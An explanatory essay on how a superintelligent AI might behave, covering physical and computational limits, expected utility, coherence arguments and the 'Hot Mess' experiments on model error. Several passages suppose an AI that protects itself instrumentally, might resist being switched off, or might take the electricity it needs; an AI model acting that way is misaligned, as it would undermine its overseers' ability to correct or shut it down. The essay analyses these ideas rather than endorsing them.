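# Whether a superintelligent AI would be bound by natural laws, manage its own extinction risk and share human motives

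## What is being asked about a superintelligent AI

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans, including large organised groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built one. Researchers and AI companies ask how one would behave because people would have to decide whether to build it and what precautions to take before they had seen it act.

People mostly predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works when their minds are roughly alike, but a superintelligence might not be like a human mind at all. Three other ideas could help us predict what it would be like. It would be a physical object, so natural laws would bind it. It couldn't pursue its aims if it were destroyed, so it might have reason to protect itself. And perhaps any sufficiently intelligent being would end up with motives like ours. These ideas differ considerably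 in how much we can learn from them.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it or who would check. Anyone who sets such a threshold relies on some view of what a system beyond it would do.

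### How far above human ability

"Smarter than people" is too loose a definition of superintelligence, since a pocket calculator is smarter than people at long division. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one far above that. The paper requires a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The system should also be faster than the experts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and so take a year or less.

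The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this limit, they could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results, but they kept the comparison with experts.

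A superintelligent AI would have to outperform humans across a broad range of domains. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each beats humans in only one. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies running at once, which makes it harder to say what its survival would mean.

Some writers doubt that intelligence forms one scale on which a machine could be far above us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that talk of intelligence growing exponentially makes sense only if intelligences can be ranked in a single order. Genewein and colleagues accept that the abilities of real systems may be jagged, strong at some tasks and weak at others. Their theory relies on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight,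 though nobody can compute that score. The doubt matters less for the threshold of the tens of thousands of experts, because a system that beats them at virtually everything comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted.

### What an agent can do and what it wants

The threshold concerns only ability. Two equally strong chess players will make very different moves if one is trying to win and the other is trying to let his daughter win, and a spectator could not tell which is which by measuring their strength.

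Predicting what a superintelligent AI would do also requires knowing its goals, and the concept of an agent is useful here. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. He does not find it obvious that every highly capable system must be an agent in this sense, but he thinks people are likely to choose to build agents because a system that can carry out a complex plan unaided is worth a lot of money. Developers already embed language models, which are not very agent-like by themselves, in software that makes plans and acts on them.

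An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach a final goal. If a woman who loves opera buys a train ticket to Milan to see a performance, the opera is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. If the performance moved to her own town, she would no longer need the ticket. An instrumental goal can be very widely shared without anyone feeling passionate about it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which nearly everyone in a modern society has reason to file, though one would not normally say that people have a drive to do so.

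Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In this sense, a more intelligent agent is better at getting what it wants, but the definition doesn't specify what it wants. His orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, is a separate claim. "Wants" need not imply feeling. If a system consistently selects actions that lead to a certain result, an observer can treat that result as its goal and use it to predict the system's behavior.

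Expected utility is the standard way to combine an agent's wants with its beliefs. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. She values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4,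 so she should leave it. Predicting her choice therefore requires knowing how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, as well as how she ranks them.

Maximising expected utility need not be selfish. A father who would rather die than let his child die can do it as well as a miser can, because the theory tells an agent how to pursue its ends, whatever they are. The theory is also about how people should choose, and it often fails to predict how they do choose. A writer who uses it to predict a superintelligence therefore assumes that the machine would come closer to the ideal than we do. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but it faces four major challenges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). These are infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison,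 imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of aims and do not undo each other. A man who sets his alarm for six every night and goes back to sleep every morning when it rings is not very coherent, even if he is intelligent.

"Coherence gap" is a working term for the difference in coherence between an AI and humans, as distinct from the difference in ability. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that most work on the dangers of AI assumes the AI would be much more coherent than humans. That assumption is uncertain. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of current models that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the incoherence in the models' errors.

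### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In conversation it is easy to slide from "it has to obey the laws of nature" to "so we know roughly how it will behave", from there to "it will want to survive, like everything in nature", and to finish at "so it will be something like us". There are four claims in that slide:

1. The AI cannot break natural laws.
2. An observer could infer its conduct from those laws.
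3. It would guard against its own extinction.
4. It would want what humans want.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the next.

Two identical computers obey the same laws of physics, yet one can print the decimals of pi while the other prints the names of rivers. The laws by themselves cannot explain why the printouts differ. The difference comes from what is in each computer's memory, and an observer with a complete description of that memory could in principle work out what the computer would print.

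Physics can make a system's behavior predictable even if the system does nothing to protect itself. An electrical fuse is designed to melt, and an electrician who knows the wire and the current can predict when it will. The fuse does nothing to make itself last. A very simple AI could be similar. A controller that ran one short calculation and then erased its own memory would be easy to predict and would do nothing to protect its future.

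An AI might also protect itself as carefully as a human does without sharing any human motives. Bostrom imagines one whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might place no value on survival for its own sake, but it would still have a reason to survive in many situations, because it could not keep counting if it were gone.

Conversely, an AI could share human motives without trying to preserve itself. A father who would die for his child has a human motive, and an AI with the same motive might let itself be destroyed.

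"It would want what humans want" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI has motives like ours, such as a liking for company or status, or that it wants humans to get what they want. Similar motives can cause conflict, as when two families bid for the same house, so a superintelligence with human motives might be a rival.

### An AI that extends a list of primes

Suppose that a superintelligence has one final goal, to extend a list of primes. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Bostrom describes a similar AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and he thinks it would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The goal of extending the list is short enough to state in full and has nothing human in it. It also can never be completed, because there is no largest prime,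 as Euclid proved.

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. The first is to know the goal its designers intended, provided they succeeded in giving it that goal. This works here because the example stipulates the AI's goal. The second applies to an AI copied from a human brain, which might inherit human motives, but this AI was not copied from anyone. The third is to ask which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal, and most of the disagreement is about this.

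So the observer knows that the AI will choose whatever action it expects to help the list of primes most. It would value praise only as a means to that end, and it would not stop at the billionth prime out of satisfaction. It would consider human welfare only to the extent that humans could help or hinder the work. The observer could also check some of the output, since an ordinary computer can test whether a number of moderate size is prime.

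The observer would know almost nothing about what the AI would do from day to day. It might start calculating at once, or spend ten years designing better hardware without adding a prime. It would need electricity, but the observer could not tell from the AI's goal whether it would ask for the electricity, pay for it or take it. If a second copy were extending the same list in another building, the AI might or might not accept being switched off. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence could devise plans that do not readily occur to us, possibly using physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. On his account, an observer can predict that the AI will pursue certain generally useful means, but not which specific actions it will take.

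Some of this ignorance would remain even if the observer could follow every plan the AI considered, because the goal "extend the list" doesn't specify a utility function. Suppose the AI can either add 1,000 primes for certain or take an even chance of adding 3,000 or none. If each prime is worth as much as the last, the gamble has an expected utility of 1,500, compared with 1,000 for the certain option, and the AI takes it. If utility grows only with the square root of the number added, the gamble has an expected utility of about 27.4, compared with 31.6 for the certain option, and the AI declines. The AI would also need a rule for weighing a prime today against a prime in a thousand years. And if the value of the list can grow without limit, the AI faces the problem of unbounded value, where two plans may both have infinite expected utility and the AI has no way to choose between them.

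If the prime-number AI is possible at all, then it is false that every superintelligence must share our motives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody will ever build such an AI, because humans, like other evolved agents, have no single utility function, truly intelligent AI agents would have to be similarly flexible, and the texts that developers train them on express a great diversity of human goals and values. This is a reasonable criticism of the example as a forecast, and it may still be true that the superintelligences people actually build, out of human writing, will probably share our motives.

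## What natural laws rule out, and how little they say about conduct

A superintelligence would run on hardware that obeys physics, whatever it wanted. Genewein and colleagues conclude that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The limits they list come from fundamental physics, the pace of events in the real world, the difficulty of rearranging matter, imperfect measurement, computational complexity and logic. They also concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. One reason is that several of the limits are far beyond anything people or machines now do.

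### Light, heat and matter

No signal travels faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so a message between two copies of an AI in those cities takes at least 57 milliseconds. A processor running at three billion cycles a second gets through about 170 million cycles in that time. Copies of an AI spread around the world would therefore have to make some decisions on old information. The delay hardly matters for anything that happens at human speed.

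Landauer's principle sets a minimum price in energy for erasing information. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell that held a 0 or a 1, so that nothing in the computer records which it was. Doing so releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

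The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough energy for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what the brain does, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. He found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough with the right software. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 gives 7 million, so physics seems to allow a 20-watt machine to do several million times as much as a brain.

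That ratio compares unlike units, though. A chip builds each floating-point operation out of many simpler logical steps, most of which discard information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the ratio would fall to 7,000, or to 70 at the top of Carlsmith's range. The ratio could also be much higher than 7 million, because a computer that kept enough of its intermediate results to retrace every step could in principle do arithmetic while erasing almost nothing. Landauer's principle would then hardly restrict it. Carlsmith called his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they leave out memory and data transfer speed, which a real machine would also need. The room for improvement is probably large, but it can't be reduced to a single number, and present hardware is far from exhausting it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu,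 2026) gives the power of a single modern AI chip as upwards of 1,000 watts and notes that computers in practice release orders of magnitude more heat than the minimum.

Bremermann's limit caps the rate at which a given mass can process information at mc²/h bits a second, where m is the mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that fits into a region of space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a one-kilogram object with a radius of ten centimetres, that is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Every existing device falls short of both figures by a factor of more than 10^20, so the supply of chips and electricity would constrain a superintelligence long before either limit did.

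Zhu and Zhu think the first natural limit on AI will be heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. They expect heat to become the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. That timing is doubtful, because all human energy use is about 20 terawatts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and computing accounts for a small part of it.

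### Waiting for the world

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for slow events. Genewein and colleagues point out that some experiments, such as those on living organisms, economies or the weather, can't be simulated precisely enough and have to run in real time. Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer means waiting two or three years for the mice to die. If a project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the thinking to about three days, but the project would still take just over a year.

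Construction also takes time, energy and materials. Genewein and colleagues add that some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be reached in a finite space with finite energy.

It is hard to say what this limit rules out, because it sets a minimum duration for one particular experiment, and a superintelligence might not need that experiment. It could run ten thousand smaller ones in parallel, or find a chemical marker in the blood that predicts a mouse's lifespan after a week. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would need at least thirty years to cure ageing assumes it would have to do the research the way we do.

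### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Even an AI that knew every law of physics exactly could not forecast everything, because in some systems small errors grow quickly. Such systems are chaotic. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of one with an error ε, and the error after t days is εe^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast fails when εe^(λt) reaches δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

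T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, derives the same formula with an extra constant multiplying ε. Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast only slightly. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. To forecast a year further ahead, the AI would have to measure about 10^55 times more precisely.

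The real atmosphere may be even harder to forecast than the formula implies. The formula treats λ as constant, but errors in small features of the weather, such as single thunderstorms, grow much faster than errors in large ones. A forecaster who removes the large errors is left with the fast-growing ones. If the first tenfold improvement added five days to the forecast, the next two and a half, and so on by halves, no amount of improvement would ever add more than ten. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it is the main reason meteorologists have put the limit of day-by-day forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. It also cites later simulations that put the limit at 17 days in the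 middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. They took 732 of its forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions of each until it matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and in a subset of 61 forecasts some skill lasted for 33 days. The adjustment used the weather that a real forecaster would be trying to predict, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can forecast a month ahead. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. They showed that a model can track the real atmosphere for a month from some starting conditions, but left open whether anyone could find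 those conditions in time to make a forecast.

AI weather models are also a poor guide to how errors grow in the real atmosphere. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four skilful models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to the training data, which record the weather coarsely and leave out its small, fast motions. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying only how much of the system's data each network received. Networks trained on all the data showed something like the butterfly effect, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.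 Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward one hour at a time was skilful for only 2.0 days.

These models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without trying to follow them. Chaos still limits their forecasts, though nobody knows exactly where the limit lies.

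Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits control. A cyclist cannot predict how her bicycle will wobble in thirty seconds, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. Similarly, a superintelligence that could not forecast next month's storms could still build a roof to withstand them.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

The physical limits rest on evidence, while some of the logical limits are proven theorems. Every test so far has confirmed that signals don't travel faster than light, but no one can prove this mathematically, and Bostrom's warning about undiscovered physical phenomena applies to it.

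In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Kurt Gödel had already proved a related theorem, that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some statement that nobody can prove or refute from those axioms.

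Ganguly points out that extra computing power does not help with either problem. He also sketches a proof that an AI in chaotic surroundings could not, in general, calculate its own prediction horizon. Other writers have used the halting problem to argue that people could not reliably predict an AI, which is a separate question.

Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. People can still often settle particular cases. For example, a program that searches for the next prime after a given number always stops, because there is no largest prime, while one that searches for an even prime greater than 2 runs forever. A superintelligence might settle many cases that we have been unable to, and we can't tell from the theorem which ones it would miss.

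For other problems a method exists but may take too long. The problem computer scientists call 3SAT can be pictured as a row of on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but n switches have 2^n settings. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed, would process about 10^92 bits. Even if it could test a setting for every bit, it could try all the settings of 305 switches but not of 310.

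The P versus NP question is whether a much faster method exists. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no method solves every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

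The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger conjecture. It holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero, as if an algorithm always had to try every setting of a fixed fraction of the switches. Researchers derived hundreds of results from it, but it is false. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that take time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation in November, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that researchers announced refutations of two other well-known hardness conjectures within the same few weeks, and argues that this makes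 it more important to find proofs of difficulty that rest on no conjecture.

A claim made in September 2026 that no superintelligence could get around the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been shown to be wrong by the end of October, without the help of a superintelligence.

The refutation has not made hard puzzles easy. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting only if the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Nobody could ever write down a puzzle that large. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, noted that the refutation also does not show that P equals NP. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026),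 in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose that the field return to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to a slightly weaker version of the refuted hypothesis, in which no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. Many of the old results still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly weaker bounds, but it is also unproved.

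A proof that a problem is hard usually concerns the worst case. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from any given position in chess, played on an n by n board, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. Yet chess programs beat every human on the ordinary board without having solved the game, because they only need to play better than their opponents. Similarly, a delivery firm can get most of the possible fuel savings from a good route without proving that no shorter one exists. A hardness result would protect us from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence needed exact answers to the hardest cases, and for most purposes it would not.

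### Benthall's argument from data

If an AI could improve its own intelligence, it might approach these limits quickly. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a shortage of data would hold it back. He started from a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that R might rise as well, since an AI would make the easy improvements first. If R also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles down to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

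Benthall then looked at prediction, which any intelligent system has to be good at. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, its initial probabilities for hypotheses, and updates it on data by Bayes' theorem. He considered four ways to improve such a predictor. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation was exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently change its prior, because by definition the prior contains whatever the system has not learned from data. Finally, it could get better data, but this requires observing the world, not just rewriting its own code. Benthall concluded that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data. He conceded that this was not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

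The argument is good against an AI that is cut off from the world and tries to become omniscient by thinking alone. It is weaker against an AI with internet access and money, which could buy hardware and pay people to run experiments. Benthall himself said that how hard it is to get data would depend on the AI's environment. He also showed that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that any actual system is near them. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical ideal learner that makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. Nobody can build it, and nobody knows how close a practical AI could come to its performance.

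The amount of data a system needs also depends on how it learns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. Current AI models do it well with about 40 years. The old estimate assumed that the forecaster would search the records for a day much like today. A neural network instead learns how weather changes in general and can apply what it learns from one region to another.

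In some fields an AI can make its own data. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero learned from about 5 million games of Go against itself. Genewein and colleagues think that data from simulations and from an AI's own interactions may make up for a shortage of high-quality human text, although training on model-generated data can make today's systems worse. Generating data works best where the rules are known exactly, as they are in Go and in mathematics. The prime-number AI would need almost no outside data to get better at finding primes, but an AI that studied ageing would need a great deal. Benthall's argument still has force there, because the AI would have to wait for mice to age.

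### What the laws leave open

Natural laws limit what any agent can do, but they don't determine which of the possible acts an agent will choose, and an agent with any power has a great many to choose from. Every way the prime-number AI might get its electricity, including theft, is consistent with the conservation of energy.

A natural law can help an observer predict what an agent will do if the observer also knows the agent's goal. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so in deep space, at about 3 K, it is about a hundredth of what it is in a warm room. An AI that wanted to find as many primes as possible with a fixed store of energy would therefore have a reason to run its computers somewhere cold, but an AI that wanted to keep a greenhouse warm would not, because it could use the waste heat. An observer who knew only Landauer's law could not tell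 which AI would go to deep space.

Some writers nevertheless try to derive a goal from physics, for instance by arguing that resisting entropy gives all agents a shared purpose. Zhu and Zhu describe the growth of complex systems as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", and conclude that people should not halt the growth of AI. But their paper sets out four futures for civilisation's energy use. In one, society puts every watt that the Earth can safely shed into more computing. In another, it keeps much of the energy that AI saves and uses less than before. Thermodynamics permits both, so it cannot determine which one society follows.

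## Coherence, and whether a more intelligent AI would have more of it

Knowing an agent's goal helps an observer predict what it will do only if the agent pursues that goal consistently. Suppose the prime-number AI bought a warehouse of processors on Monday, sold them at a loss on Tuesday and bought them back on Wednesday. An observer who knew that it wanted primes would have wrongly expected it to keep the processors.

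Writers on AI use "coherent" to mean at least three things. It can mean that an agent always chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. It can mean that the agent's choices all serve one simple goal, such as extending a list of primes. Or it can mean only that the agent, unlike the AI with the warehouse, doesn't defeat its own goals.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A woman who cares about her children and her garden, and always trades them off at the same rate, fits a utility function but has no single simple goal. A gambler who wants only money has a single simple goal, but he works against it by gambling away his wages every Friday.

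### Paying to end up where one began

The usual reason for expecting a capable agent to fit a utility function is that otherwise it could lose money for nothing. Suppose a traveller choosing between tickets prefers Paris to Rome, Madrid to Paris, and Rome to Madrid, and would pay more than £1 for each swap. He starts with a ticket to Rome and £100. A dealer charges him £1 to swap it for a ticket to Paris, £1 to swap that for one to Madrid, and £1 to swap that for one to Rome. He preferred what he got at every step, yet he has his original ticket back and only £97. After 33 rounds he has £1 left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

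Even a traveller who foresees the whole sequence of swaps may accept them all, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose the dealer will make exactly three offers whatever the traveller does, each for the ticket he prefers to the one he holds. The traveller reasons backwards from the last offer. He will accept it whichever ticket he then holds and, knowing this, he will accept the second as well. Refusing the first would therefore leave him with Madrid and £98, while accepting it would leave him with Rome and £97. He prefers Rome to Madrid by more than £1, so he accepts and pays £3 in total for nothing. He could avoid this by resolving at the start to make no swaps and sticking to it, but then he would no longer be acting on his preferences at each step.

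John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s how conditions of this kind lead to expected utility. Their theorem is about an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
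- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it values exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is, and likewise at any other odds.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

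The theorem doesn't show that any real agent meets the conditions, or that more intelligent agents come closer to meeting them. It also doesn't limit what the agent values.

### Two objections to the coherence argument

One objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function. If the traveller's utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of ticket swaps he made and 0 to every other possible history, then he maximised expected utility. So if a utility function can range over entire histories, we learn nothing about what a superintelligence will do from knowing that it has one.

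The natural reply is to fix in advance what counts as an outcome. If only the ticket and the money count, no utility function fits the traveller, so an observer can test for coherence. Another reply is that some utility functions are much shorter than the behavior they explain. A function like "extend the list of primes" predicts much of what the agent will do next, which a list of everything it has done does not. I find both replies reasonable, but both assume something about what the agent cares about, and the theorem doesn't supply that assumption.

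The other objection concerns completeness. Robert Aumann proved a weaker version of the theorem without that condition in 1962. Suppose a violinist can't rank a post in a Vienna orchestra against a teaching job in her home town. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, an extra £100 a year would make her prefer Vienna, and it doesn't. If she swaps the Vienna post with the extra £100 for the teaching job, and then swaps the teaching job for the Vienna post without the £100, neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up £100 a year worse off.

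She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Under that rule she refuses the second swap and loses nothing, so incomplete preferences need not make an agent exploitable. As a defender of completeness can point out, she now behaves exactly like someone who prefers teaching to the plain Vienna post. But if she had started with the teaching job plus £100 and swapped it for Vienna, the same rule would have made her behave like someone who prefers Vienna. An observer who knew her preferences but not the order of the offers could not have predicted which job she would seem to prefer.

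These arguments give a capable agent much more reason to get rid of habits that cause it large losses than habits that cause small ones. They don't show that it would end up with a simple goal.

### A survey of sixty entities

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tried to find out whether more intelligent entities are more coherent by asking fellow scientists. Four people together listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each rater.

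The raters judged smarter entities to be less coherent, and this held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged the models far less coherent than living creatures.

He also called the survey a pilot, and it is weak evidence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, probably in part because of the question. As Hägele and colleagues restate it, the raters had to judge in a single ranking how well one fixed utility function explained an entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermined itself. In the discussion under RobertM's (2026) *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter suggested that this wording makes a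 thermostat more coherent than Google because Google pursues more complicated aims. Sohl-Dickstein noted that people may see incoherence wherever they can't follow an animal's reasons, in which case a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to understand.

### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors replaced opinions with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026. They gave a model the same task many times, usually 30, and split its error into two parts:

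error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that the model repeats every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, added up over all the questions. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

For example, suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and A is correct. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers A four times in ten, and B, C and D twice each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Its average error is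 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which leaves 0.72 for variance, or 60 per cent of the error. The table compares this model with two others.

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate of the three models has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes are not systematic. The example uses the Brier score, one of three error measures the researchers tried. Their main findings use another, based on the logarithms of probabilities, and all three measures gave similar results.

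The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. On the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

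The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

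The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on everything. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the general knowledge test.

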